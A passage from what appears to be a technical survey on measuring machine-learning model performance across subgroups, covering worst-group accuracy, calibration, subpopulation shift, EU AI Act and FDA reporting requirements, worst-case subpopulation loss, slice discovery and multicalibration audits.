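| Average accuracy, expected mix | What share of answers will be right in use? | 94.4% | 89.5% | D |
| Equal-weight accuracy | How accurate is the model if every group matters equally? | 88.0% | 87.5% | D |
| Worst-group accuracy | How low could the average fall if only the mix changed? | 80% | 85% | E |
| Largest accuracy gap | How unequal is accuracy between groups? | 16 points | 5 points | E |
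| Highest false negative rate | What share of sick people does the model miss, in the group where it misses most? | 20% | 35% | D |
| False negative gap | How unequal is that share between groups? | 15 points | 10 points | E |
| Highest false positive rate | What share of healthy people get a false alarm, in the group with most? | 20% | 10% | E |
| Largest calibration error of warnings | How far is the stated risk from the true one? | under 1 point | 13 points | D |

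Average accuracy on the expected mix suits a developer who trusts the forecast and thinks all errors are equally bad. It ignores who gets the errors. Model D stays ahead on this measure until the rare group makes up about 55% of patients. The developer can also raise the figure by changing the forecast. If the rare group's expected share drops from 10% to 5%, model D's average rises to 95.2%, and no patient gets a better answer. (With a doubtful forecast, δ-worst accuracy covers the mixes around it.)

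Equal-weight accuracy doesn't need a forecast, but it depends on how someone divides the population. If the developer splits the common group in two by hospital, and model D is 96% accurate in both halves, its equal-weight accuracy rises from 88.0% to 90.7%. The measure also ignores group size, so a one-point gain for ten people cancels out a one-point loss for ten thousand.

Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure performance outside the worst group. Model E could lose five points of accuracy in the common group without any change in its worst-group accuracy. A developer can also raise the metric by merging the worst group with a better-served one. Merging the rare group into the common one would give model D a worst-group accuracy of 94.4%.

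The worst group can also differ between models. Octadion and colleagues studied worst-group coverage, a related measure for models that can give several candidate answers. When standard models used one threshold for all groups, the same group had the lowest coverage in 85% to 100% of evaluations. With a separate threshold for each group, no group had the lowest coverage in more than 41% of evaluations. An evaluator should therefore name the worst group alongside its score.

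Ranking models by the gap between groups is risky, and levelling down is not the only reason. Model E has a smaller gap in false negatives than model D, but it misses more sick people in both groups.

False negative and false positive rates each measure only one kind of error, and a developer can lower either one by moving the threshold for a warning. A model that warns everybody has a false negative rate of zero in every group, so an evaluator needs to report both rates.

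Counting false alarms and missed cases separately can change which model looks better for the rare group. Per 1,000 people in that group, model E causes 80 fewer false alarms than model D but misses 30 more sick people. Model E is better for them only if a missed case does less than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. For most serious diseases, a missed case probably does much more harm than that, so model D would be better for this group even though model E has the higher worst-group accuracy.

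Calibration doesn't measure whether a model can tell patients apart. A program that gives everyone a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated in both groups but useless to a doctor. Model D's warnings in the rare group are also calibrated, although half of them are false alarms.

All of these measures except calibration can be calculated from four counts per group. If the developer publishes the counts, readers can work out whichever measure fits their own decision.

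### What counts as a group

A program that labels everyone healthy is 80% accurate in both groups. It matches model D's worst-group accuracy and has no gaps between the groups and no false alarms, but it misses every case of disease.

One remedy is to define each group partly by the right answer, as researchers do with Waterbirds and CelebA. This example then has four groups: sick and healthy people from the common group, and sick and healthy people from the rare one. The program that labels everyone healthy now has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

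This definition also reverses the ranking of the two models. Model D's worst-group accuracy is still 80%, but model E's drops to 65%, its accuracy for sick people in the rare group. Two evaluators who define groups differently could therefore report "worst-group accuracy" from the same test results and recommend different models. An auditor who compares men with women usually doesn't also divide them by the correct answer, so results from the research benchmarks don't carry over directly to the audit.

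### Worst-group accuracy across 10,000 models

Yang and colleagues examined how such metrics relate to each other in real data. They trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms and 12 data sets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random settings, kept the best and repeated the training three times.

They treat each input as a combination of core features, which indicate the right answer, and attributes such as a background, which don't. Write c for the core features, a for the attributes and y for the answer. Bayes' rule then gives

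P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y).

They assume that the first factor is the same in training and in use. The second depends on the attributes and the third on how common each answer is. This leads to four basic kinds of subpopulation shift:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with a particular answer in training but not in use.
- Attribute imbalance: an attribute is much rarer than others in training but not in use.
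- Class imbalance: an answer is much rarer than others in training but not in use.
- Attribute generalisation: an attribute that occurs in use is missing from the training data.

A data set can have several at once. Waterbirds has the first three.

When trained without group labels, the algorithms helped with spurious correlation and class imbalance but did little for the other two. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with strong class imbalance, the best algorithm raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. On MultiNLI, which has attribute imbalance, the best one reached 66.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training. A high worst-group score on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will protect a group that is merely rare.

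### Metrics that get worse

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have higher equal-weight accuracy. But these models often had lower precision on their least precise class and higher expected calibration error. Precision is the share of cases assigned to a class that belong to it. Expected calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

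The table gives their results when the developers had group labels for both training and choosing models.

| | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Lowest precision (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, standard | 62.6 | 76.4 | 3.3 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.0 | 61.5 | 8.0 |
| Online comments, standard | 63.7 | 57.8 | 8.1 |
| Online comments, group DRO | 70.6 | 49.6 | 12.2 |
| Waterbirds, standard | 69.1 | 60.7 | 12.9 |
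| Waterbirds, group DRO | 78.6 | 70.9 | 9.1 |

On CelebA, group DRO finds more blond men partly by calling more people blond, and 38.5% of the people it called blond weren't. If blond men were the standard model's worst group, as they usually are, group DRO correctly classified at least 47 more of the 180 blond men in the test set than the standard model did. But its average accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 95.1% for the standard model, so it made about 740 more errors on the 19,962 test pictures.

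An extreme case is an algorithm that makes the network's internal features similar across groups. On CelebA it had the highest precision of any algorithm, 90.1%, but only 24.4% accuracy on its worst group.

Yang and colleagues' claim that the trade-off is fundamental seems too strong, because group DRO improved all three measures on Waterbirds. A likely reason is that precision depends on the mix of groups in the test set. In the Waterbirds test set, half of each kind of bird is on the unusual background, so a model that stops relying on backgrounds avoids many errors. Blond men are rare in the CelebA test set, so there are few errors to remove, and a model that predicts "blond" more readily can misclassify many non-blond people.

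Precision also falls when a disease becomes rarer among a tool's users, even if the tool's error rates stay the same, so an evaluator who reports precision should say which mix of users it applies to.

### Choosing a model by its worst class

Developers need a metric for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Worst-group accuracy requires group labels in the validation data, the labelled data set aside for these choices. Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy across the classes, such as "blond" and "not blond", so it requires only the class labels that developers already have.

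Yang and colleagues tested how much accuracy a developer loses by using criteria like this one to decide when to stop. They compared each choice with the best possible choice, which requires knowing worst-group accuracy on the test data.

| Points of worst-group accuracy lost | All 12 data sets | CelebA | CheXpert | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose by worst-class accuracy | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
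| Choose by mean class accuracy | 3.4 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Choose by average accuracy | 10.2 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 7.2 |
| Choose by calibration error | 17.9 | 20.5 | 20.3 | 11.0 |

Worst-class accuracy was the best criterion on 10 of the 12 data sets, which makes it a very good default for a developer without group labels. But it was only slightly better than average accuracy on a set of X-rays from two hospitals, in which the hospital was a misleading clue to pneumonia. Choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 6.9 points there, and choosing by average accuracy lost 8.2.

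The way researchers define the groups helps explain the success. If all the examples in each group have the same correct label, the accuracy for a class is a weighted average of the accuracies of its groups, so a model with low worst-class accuracy must do at least as badly on one or more groups. But a model with high worst-class accuracy can still do badly on a small group if its accuracy on a larger group in the same class is high.

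The criterion is less reliable when the groups are defined without using the right answer. With the expected mix, model D's worst-class accuracy is 93.5% and model E's is 74.0%, so a developer would choose D. D does have the higher worst-group accuracy if the groups combine patient type with disease, but E has the higher worst-group accuracy if the groups are just the two patient types.

No criterion can replace group labels in every case. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) argues that for any imperfect model, someone could define a group that consists only of its errors, which would make worst-group accuracy zero. A developer without labels therefore has to assume something about which groups matter. A developer who uses worst-class accuracy assumes that they lie within the class where the model is least accurate.

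Researchers still use group labels when they have them. *ProME* (2026) describes a method that trains without group labels but uses them in the validation data to choose a model.

Even with group labels, worst-group accuracy isn't always the best criterion for choosing a model that will have high worst-group accuracy on test data. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) reports tests on images with artificially biased groups. When the groups were more diverse, choosing by the mean accuracy of the three worst groups led to higher worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the worst group alone. In one setting, even average accuracy was a slightly better criterion. Sampling error is a plausible cause, since the lowest of many noisy figures may be low by chance. A developer can use a steadier measure to choose the model and still report its worst-group accuracy as the final result.

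### When the minority group itself changes

When the mix of groups changes, average accuracy is guaranteed to stay at or above worst-group accuracy only if the kinds of cases within each group stay the same, which is least certain for a small group.

Jo, Kim and Chae tested what happens when it fails, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. They changed CelebA so that the blond men in the training pictures never wore glasses and those in the test pictures always did. They left the other three groups unchanged.

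| CelebA accuracy (%) | Worst group, original | Worst group, glasses | Average, original | Average, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Progressive data expansion | 91.0 | 56.3 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| Their method | 90.4 | 72.1 | 92.7 | 91.3 |

Group DRO lost 29.5 points on its worst group but only 0.2 on average, because blond men have so little weight in the average. Progressive data expansion, which starts training on a balanced set and gradually adds more data, had the highest worst-group accuracy of the three methods on the original test and the lowest after the change. So ranking methods by the standard worst-group score can give the wrong order for a group whose members change.

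Their own method allows for two kinds of uncertainty. Like group DRO, it trains for the least favourable mix of groups. It also moves each training example, within a set limit, to where the model's loss is higher, so that the model trains on cases slightly different from those in the data. The limit is ε/√n for a group with n examples, where the developer chooses ε. Examples in a group of 56 can therefore move about eight times as far as those in a group of 3,498. The fall was smaller with this method, but it was still 18 points.

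A complete switch from no glasses to glasses is a deliberately hard test, and most real groups will change less. The researchers made a milder change on Waterbirds, where the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. Worst-group accuracy for group DRO rose from 90.6% to 91.7%. However, three species of landbird were labelled "waterbird" in the original test data, and correcting those labels raises the original score to 94.1%. The change in species therefore did lower accuracy, but the wrong labels hid the drop, as label errors can in any small group.

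If the evaluator had listed blond men with glasses as a separate group, that group would have been missing from training. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, studied such cases by removing one group at a time from the training and validation data and leaving the test data unchanged. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy, averaged over the choice of removed group, fell from 91.0% to 67.8% on CelebA and from 87.3% to 42.3% on Waterbirds.

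Their method learns a separate score for each attribute and adds the scores up. It can then classify a waterbird on land after training only on waterbirds on water and landbirds on both backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy fell much less, from 89.0% to 81.8% on CelebA and from 86.0% to 78.7% on Waterbirds. This is progress on groups that Yang and colleagues found no algorithm could help, but only if each attribute, such as a land background, appears somewhere in training. If a group is missing from the test data too, worst-group accuracy can't show how the model performs on it.

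### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts the strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires a provider's instructions to describe, "when appropriate", how the system performs for specific persons or groups on which it is meant to be used. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover accuracy for those groups as well as the expected overall accuracy. The Act doesn't list the groups to report, prescribe one of the metrics above or set a maximum gap.

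These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay first among the changes that companies need to plan for. The amending law gives late technical standards as one reason for relieving companies. Providers still have no finished European standard for measuring accuracy by group.

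Providers of high-risk systems will also have to detect, prevent and correct bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. To do this, they often need data on people's ethnicity, health or other sensitive details, which data protection law restricts. The original Act let these providers use such data in exceptional cases. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, where it is strictly necessary and under the same safeguards. The European Parliament and Council made the permission available before the high-risk duties apply so that providers can start testing for bias early.

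A new rule in the AI Act lets the European Commission limit some duties for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equal or better protection. The rule appears in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and covers duties under Articles 9 to 15, among others. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit, so manufacturers can't yet be sure which group-level reports the Act will require from them.

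### What US guidance recommends for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers group results in more detail, but only as recommendations. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) warns that if a manufacturer evaluates only the total population, good results in some subgroups may hide poor ones in others. It adds that a device could be unsafe for a group for which it performs poorly, which may limit the patients it can be sold for.

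The guidance recommends that manufacturers plan their subgroup analysis as part of the study. The groups should generally include sex, age, race and ethnicity, disease characteristics, the clinical site, the equipment that collected the data and, where relevant, the user's level of skill. This list is broader than the one most fairness audits use, which is sensible because a model can fail on one brand of camera as easily as on one group of patients.

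A manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a subgroup should test enough of its members to support the claim statistically. If the manufacturer makes no such claim, the FDA asks only for reasonable numbers of patients in each group. If the study has no demographic data, the manufacturer should explain why the data are missing, why the evaluation is still adequate and how it has controlled the risk.

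The document is a draft from January 2025, and the FDA marks it as not for implementation. The agency made finalising it one of its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Even the final version won't be binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means a recommendation, and manufacturers can use another approach that satisfies the law.

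The draft also lists changing patient populations among the reasons a device's performance may decline after it goes on sale, and recommends that manufacturers have a plan to monitor performance. A manufacturer that tracks only overall accuracy could follow that advice and still miss a decline in accuracy for a small group.

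## What can be measured when the relevant groups are unknown?

An evaluator can't report accuracy for a group that nobody has thought to list. But evaluators often know something about each case, such as a patient's age or where a photograph was taken. They can use that information to estimate how badly a model does on the tenth or fifth of the population it serves worst, whoever those people are. They can also search the test data for groups that the model fails. Both results depend heavily on which information the evaluator uses.

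### The worst-served share of the population

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, study a measure that needs no list of groups. The evaluator chooses some attributes, written Z, and a minimum share of the population, α (alpha). For each value z of the attributes, μ(z) is the model's expected loss on cases with that value. The worst-case subpopulation loss is then

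W_α = the highest average of μ(Z) over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the population.

A subpopulation here can be any mixture of values of Z. The worst one of size α is the share α of cases with the highest expected loss, and W_α is the average expected loss of those cases. Financial analysts call this quantity conditional value-at-risk and use it to measure, for example, the average loss in the worst 5% of an investment's outcomes.

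Suppose the attributes divide a model's users into five cells:

| Cell | Share of users | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 15% | 10% |
| 4 | 7% | 20% |
| 5 | 3% | 40% |

The average error is 7.6%. Cells 4 and 5 together make up the worst tenth, which has an average error of

(7 × 20 + 3 × 40) / 10 = 26%.

The 5% of users with the highest error comprise all of cell 5 and part of cell 4, and their average error is 32%. The average error is 16.4% for the worst quarter of users and 11.2% for the worst half.

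Li and colleagues calculate the measure with an equivalent formula:

W_α = the minimum, over all numbers η, of η + (1/α) × the mean of max(μ(Z) − η, 0).

The best η (eta) is the loss that separates the worst share α from everyone else. In the example, η = 20% gives 20 + (0.03 × 20) / 0.10 = 26%, as before. With this formula, a computer searches for one number instead of comparing infinitely many subpopulations.

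The measure also gives an upper limit on the average error after a change in the mix. If a subpopulation makes up at least a tenth of the population, no cell can be more than ten times as common in it as in the whole. So if the cases within each cell stay the same and no cell becomes more than ten times as common as it is now, the average error can't exceed 26%. It reaches 26% if cell 4 grows to 70% of users and cell 5 to 30%. The δ-worst accuracy described earlier is based on a limit on the total change in the mix rather than on the growth of each cell.

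An evaluator who can't choose a value of α can instead set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest subpopulation size at which W_α stays within it. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness, and a smaller certificate is better. With a maximum of 15%, the certificate in the example is about 29%. The three hardest cells make up 25% of users and have an average error of 16.4%, and adding users from cell 2 equal to about 4% of all users brings that average down to 15%. Every subpopulation with at least 29% of the users therefore has an average error of 15% or less. The certificate does not cover smaller subpopulations, such as the 3% of users with an error rate of 40%.

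### Estimating the loss from test data

If Z divides patients into five large cells, an evaluator can count the errors in each. If Z consists of age, weight and twenty genetic markers, hardly any two patients have the same value. The evaluator can then see whether the model was wrong about one patient, but not how often it would be wrong about patients like that one.

To estimate the measure, Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's loss from Z. On separate test data, they average the predicted losses over the share α of cases with the highest predictions. To correct for errors in the predictions, they add the average difference between actual and predicted loss in those cases. They repeat the procedure with different parts of the data used for training and testing, and average the results.

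After the correction, the estimate is roughly the actual average loss on the cases for which the second model predicted the highest loss. If the second model ranks the cases badly, the estimate tends to be too low because it averages over the wrong cases. If the ranking were random, the "worst tenth" in the example would have an error of about 7.6%, and the evaluator would conclude that the model being evaluated worked equally well for everyone.

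Li and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate converges to the true value at the usual statistical rate, even if the second model learns more slowly. Their finite-sample error bounds grow in proportion to 1/α, so smaller subpopulations need more data. They also argue that the proof for a similar estimator by Subbaswamy and colleagues is faulty.

### Warfarin doses and satellite images

Warfarin is a common blood thinner, and the right dose can vary tenfold between patients. Li and colleagues used data on 4,788 patients to compare four types of model that predict the dose. Earlier research had found that simple linear regression was at least as accurate on average as more complicated models. They checked whether linear regression nevertheless did worse for unusual patients, with every available feature included in Z.

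The four models had similar losses at every subpopulation size down to 5%, which is a good reason to use the simplest one. But all four did badly on the worst 5%, where the loss was up to six times the average. The loss is the squared error in the square root of the dose, so a sixfold loss corresponds to a typical error about 2.4 times as large on that scale. Comparing the models only with each other would not have revealed this problem, because all four had it.

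The second test used the satellite images described earlier, which models classify into 62 types of land use. Li and colleagues took four models with similar accuracy on images from 2013 or before. They calculated each model's worst-case loss on those images, then tested the models on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Accuracy, older images | Loss, older images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images of Africa | Loss, later images of Africa |
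|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, standard training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

Someone who chose by average loss on the older images would have picked the DenseNet with invariant training, which had the lowest accuracy on the later ones. The worst-case loss was lowest for CLIP WiSE-FT, which was the most accurate on the later images, both overall and in Africa. This is encouraging, because the evaluator could have made the better choice without the later images. But this is only one comparison of four models, and researchers already had reason to expect the CLIP model to be robust. The loss also penalises confident mistakes heavily. In Africa, the standard DenseNet was only five points less accurate than CLIP WiSE-FT but had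 a 76% higher loss, so part of the difference in loss is probably due to overconfidence.

### Choosing the attributes

The choice of Z matters as much as the choice of α. If Z is empty, every subpopulation has the average loss. If Z includes the whole input and the right answer, each case is effectively its own cell. The worst subpopulation then consists of the model's mistakes, plus some correct answers if the mistakes don't fill the required share α.

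The table applies different choices of Z to the same model and users. In the second row, the evaluator has recorded too little to tell cells 3, 4 and 5 apart.

| What Z distinguishes | Error in the worst tenth | Certificate at 15% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6% | every size passes |
| Three cells (3, 4 and 5 merged) | 16.4% | 29% |
| Five cells | 26% | 29% |
| Every single case | 76% | 51% |

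The last row is no more useful than average accuracy for comparing models. Without any restriction, the error in the worst share α is the average error divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%. Two models with the same average error would get the same result, even if one concentrated its mistakes on a single community and the other spread them evenly. The measure can add information to average accuracy only if Z leaves something out.

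Li and colleagues suggest basing α on a known group. For instance, a hospital that wants good results for patients aged 50 or over of every race can use the share of the rarest such group, which is 5% in the warfarin data. On the choice of Z, they note that age and race together revealed much larger differences in the warfarin errors than either did alone. On the satellite images, the worst-case loss rose sharply when they added land-use type to location, date and weather. An evaluator should publish Z and α with the result, since a developer could make a model look better by leaving out an attribute that reveals large errors.

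Attributes that don't describe people can matter too. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited models that classify faces as male or female. They combined race and age with lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses, and found groups for which a model's accuracy was up to 26.43 percentage points below its overall accuracy. An audit by race and age alone can miss such a group, because the model may misclassify its members only in poor light.

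Adding attributes soon makes the groups too small to measure reliably. Five attributes with four values each define 1,024 groups, so a test set of 10,000 pictures would have about ten per group on average. Aslam and colleagues rank only groups above a minimum size, which avoids very unreliable figures but leaves out the rarest combinations.

The worst-case loss doesn't show who is in the worst tenth. That tenth may include several kinds of people who have nothing in common except that the model performs poorly for them. To repair the model, a developer usually needs a description of at least one group for which it performs poorly.

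### Clustering what the model has learned

A developer whose data has no useful attributes can look for groups in the features the model computes. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) describe a method called GEORGE. They train an image classifier in the standard way and record the features its next-to-last layer computes for each picture. Within each class, they then group pictures with similar features into clusters and measure the model's accuracy on each cluster.

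This should work because the model's answer depends only on a picture's features. If two kinds of picture had the same distribution of features, the model would be equally accurate on both. So a difference in accuracy means that the features differ at least somewhat, and a larger difference makes the two kinds easier to separate.

In practice, the clusters usually revealed a problem but made it look smaller than it was.

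| Accuracy (%) | Average | Worst cluster | True worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 97.3 | 76.8 | 63.3 |
| Waterbirds, trained on the clusters | 95.5 | 93.5 | 76.2 |
| CelebA, standard training | 95.7 | 59.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, trained on the clusters | 94.8 | 71.8 | 52.4 |

The clusters are too mixed to give the true figure. On CelebA, one cluster contained 90% of the blond men, but they made up only 13% of it. (On Waterbirds, part of the error comes from the usual reweighting of the test groups. Without that reweighting, the worst cluster was within two points of the true worst group.)

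The estimates were further off after Sohoni and colleagues retrained the models to do well on the clusters. For Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst cluster was then 93.5%, 17 points above the true worst-group accuracy. Retraining did help the worst group, though somewhat less than the clusters indicated. A developer who trains on discovered groups therefore shouldn't judge success by those groups alone.

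The method can also find groups that nobody had labelled. Sohoni and colleagues applied it to photographs of skin lesions, which a model classified as malignant or benign. About half of the benign pictures contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 60% of the runs, the method also split the benign pictures without a patch into two clusters. Doctors had needed a biopsy for 77% of the lesions in one cluster and less than 7% in the other.

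The model was much worse at telling cancers from these harder benign lesions, which is the task doctors are most likely to want help with. It ranked a random malignant picture above a random benign one 95.6% of the time overall, but 87.2% when the benign lesion had no patch and had needed a biopsy.

Clustering can still miss small groups. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard methods often missed them even when the groups were clearly separate, so they made too many clusters and then filtered out the spurious ones. Clustering features from a separate, pretrained network worked better than clustering the model's own features on CelebA, but worse on Waterbirds.

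A person also has to look at the pictures in a cluster to see what they have in common. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reduces that work by using models that first predict concepts a person can understand, but it may do worse when the concepts are noisy or incomplete. *GH-ESD* (2025), which looks for failures on individual objects within a picture, points out that researchers have mostly tested such methods on simplified shortcuts like the one in Waterbirds. Success on those shortcuts is weaker evidence that a method will find unexpected failures.

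### Searching through recorded attributes

A group is easier to understand if the search describes it in words from the start, such as "women with a college degree". Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, do this with a tool called Slice Finder. It reports groups in which the model's loss is higher by at least a set amount and the difference is statistically significant. It first tests groups with one condition, such as "women", then adds a second condition to groups that don't meet these criteria, and so on. A simpler version, which uses a decision tree, is faster but can't find overlapping groups.

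Slice Finder has to divide numbers such as age into bands before it starts. If the model performs poorly for people under 25 and the bands are 20–29 and 30–39, the 20–29 band mixes people for whom the model performs poorly with people for whom it performs well. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids this problem with a test adapted from psychology, where researchers use similar methods to check whether an exam question is unfairly hard for some people.

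FairTree sorts the cases by an attribute such as age. It then goes through them in order, keeping a running total of each prediction error minus the average error. If the model treats all ages alike, the total stays fairly close to zero. If it overestimates for young people, the total climbs at first and then falls back. The test statistic is

largest distance of the running total from zero / (standard deviation of the errors × √n),

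where n is the number of cases. A value above about 1.36 is significant at the 5% level.

For example, suppose there are 100 cases, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the 20 youngest people have errors 0.8 above average. The total reaches 16 after those 20 cases, so the statistic is 16 / 10 = 1.6. FairTree then splits the data at that age and repeats the search in each half.

It also runs the test on squared errors to distinguish predictions that are consistently too high or too low for a group from predictions that are just erratic. Debelak suggests changing the training method for the first problem and collecting more data for the second.

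In one set of simulations, Debelak used samples of 500 and added an extra error of half a standard deviation to the predictions for a minority. FairTree detected a difference in 91% of the samples when the minority had 100 members, but in only 32% when it had 50. When the extra error was a full standard deviation, FairTree detected a difference for a minority of 50 in 94% of the samples. So if FairTree finds no difference in a sample like these, that is decent evidence against a large gap for a group of 50, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

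FairTree can also identify the wrong attribute as the source of a problem. In another simulation, the model penalised essays on one topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree always found a problem, but it identified topic alone as the source in only 66% of the samples. In the rest, an auditor might have concluded that the model discriminated by sex.

Debelak used census data to show the harm from grouping ages into bands, adding a constant error to the predictions for everyone under 25. When ages were in ten-year bands, FairTree placed the cutoff at 35 instead of 25. SliceLine, a faster relative of Slice Finder, did not detect the added errors and flagged men instead. SliceLine also did poorly in most of the simulations, but Debelak designed those to evaluate FairTree, and they may not represent the data SliceLine suits best.

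Neither approach can find a group that the recorded attributes don't describe. OODSelect, described earlier, isn't limited to groups those attributes describe, but the examples it selects may not match any recognisable group.

### Auditing many overlapping groups

Checking each attribute separately can miss low accuracy in groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose a test has equal numbers of young men, young women, older men and older women. If accuracy is 95% for young men and older women but 65% for young women and older men, it is 80% for men, women, young people and older people.

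Decisions can be fair for each attribute but substantially unfair for combinations of attributes. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) study this problem for decisions such as loan approvals. They call it fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common fairness methods often produce this pattern in practice.

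The number of combinations grows too quickly for an auditor to check them all. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is essentially as hard as a well-known learning problem. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants, but 70% of those in a group that makes up a tenth of applicants. Someone who guesses "approved" for members of that group and "rejected" for everyone else is right 54% of the time. An unfairly treated group therefore gives a rule that predicts the decisions slightly better than chance, and a rule like that can be used to find an unfairly treated group.

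In the worst case, no known method can find these rules efficiently, but standard machine-learning methods often do well in practice. The auditor can therefore train a model to look for them. If it finds a rule that also works on new data, the auditor has evidence of a problem. If it finds nothing, there may be no such group, or the model may have been too weak to find it.

*Multiaccuracy* (2018) uses the same idea to check and correct predicted probabilities. The auditor needs only the model's outputs and a small labelled sample. The auditor trains a second model to predict where the first one's probabilities are too high or too low, corrects them there, and repeats the search. A model is multiaccurate if its average prediction is close to the actual rate in every group that the second model can represent.

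Multicalibration is stricter because it requires the predictions to be right at each level of predicted risk within each group. Suppose a model gives half of a group a 20% risk and the other half a 60% risk, but 40% of each half are ill. The group's average prediction is 40%, which is exactly right, so the model passes the first test for this group but fails multicalibration.

An audit's findings depend on the second model, the auditor. In the simulations of *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), an auditor that could fit straight-line patterns in the errors was often much more effective than one that could only add a constant. Whether the auditor had group information also mattered.

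In practice, auditors often fall back on a fixed list of groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) checks overlapping groups based on recorded attributes, and warns that a common measure of violations hides errors in small groups. This measure multiplies a group's calibration error by its share of the data. If predictions are 20 points too low for 1% of people, the violation is 0.2 points, the same as for a half-point error for 40% of people. An auditor who sets a single limit for all violations could therefore approve a model that badly misjudges a rare group. Auditors can avoid this by also reporting the calibration error within each group.

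*On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which examines skin cancer detection, makes the related criticism that an influential audit method checks only predefined groups and needs many samples. It favours a running-total test, developed by other researchers and broadly similar to Debelak's, that covers all the subgroups appearing in the audit data.

Companies have been slow to adopt multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2025) gives three likely reasons. Users must specify the groups, which they find difficult. The methods also don't scale well, and their corrections can make other measures worse. The paper's method doesn't need a list of groups, and Meta uses it in hundreds of models. This shows that such corrections are practical for a large company, at least if it collects plenty of labelled outcomes.

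As with ordinary calibration, a model can pass either test without being able to tell sick people from healthy ones.

### When only some groups have names

Developers often know some of the groups that matter but not all of them. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that protecting the groups they know about can be harmful.

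Take any division of the population into two or more groups. Their theorem is that there is always at least one group for which the following holds. If the developer leaves it off the list and trains with group DRO on the rest, then either

- standard training was already the best choice for the named groups, so the extra protection achieves nothing, or
- at least one of the best models for the named groups has a higher loss on the missing group than standard training does.

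The proof starts from the fact that standard training gives the lowest average loss. Any model with different group losses must therefore be worse for at least one group, since otherwise its average would be lower. Now consider the model that group DRO would choose with a complete list. If it differs from the standard model, it is worse for some group, and that is the group to leave off. Without that group, either the same model remains one of the best choices, or a new model achieves a lower worst loss on the named groups. The new model can't also be better for the missing group than the first robust model was, because it would then have been the better choice with the complete list. In both cases the missing group does worse than under standard training. (A similar argument covers the case where the standard and robust models are the same.)

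An invented example shows what this can do to an evaluation. The developer has named groups 1 and 2 but not group 3.

| Error rate (%) | Group 1 (80% of users) | Group 2 (10%) | Group 3 (10%), not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Group DRO on groups 1 and 2 | 8 | 12 | 25 |

Worst-group accuracy on the named groups rises from 80% to 88%, so a report that covers only those groups would show a clear improvement, even though true worst-group accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

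The theorem implies that a good result for the named groups doesn't guarantee a good result for the others. It doesn't show that every missing group is harmed, or how large the harm is, and the group it identifies might be one that no developer would overlook.

### Tests with no, partial and full knowledge

Gourabathina and colleagues also propose MARLA, a training method that fits the model without group labels. It starts with a standard model and a held-out part of the training data. It gives more weight to examples where the model assigned a low probability to the right answer, and finds the few directions in the model's features along which those examples vary most. It then learns a small correction to the model's scores that uses only those directions.

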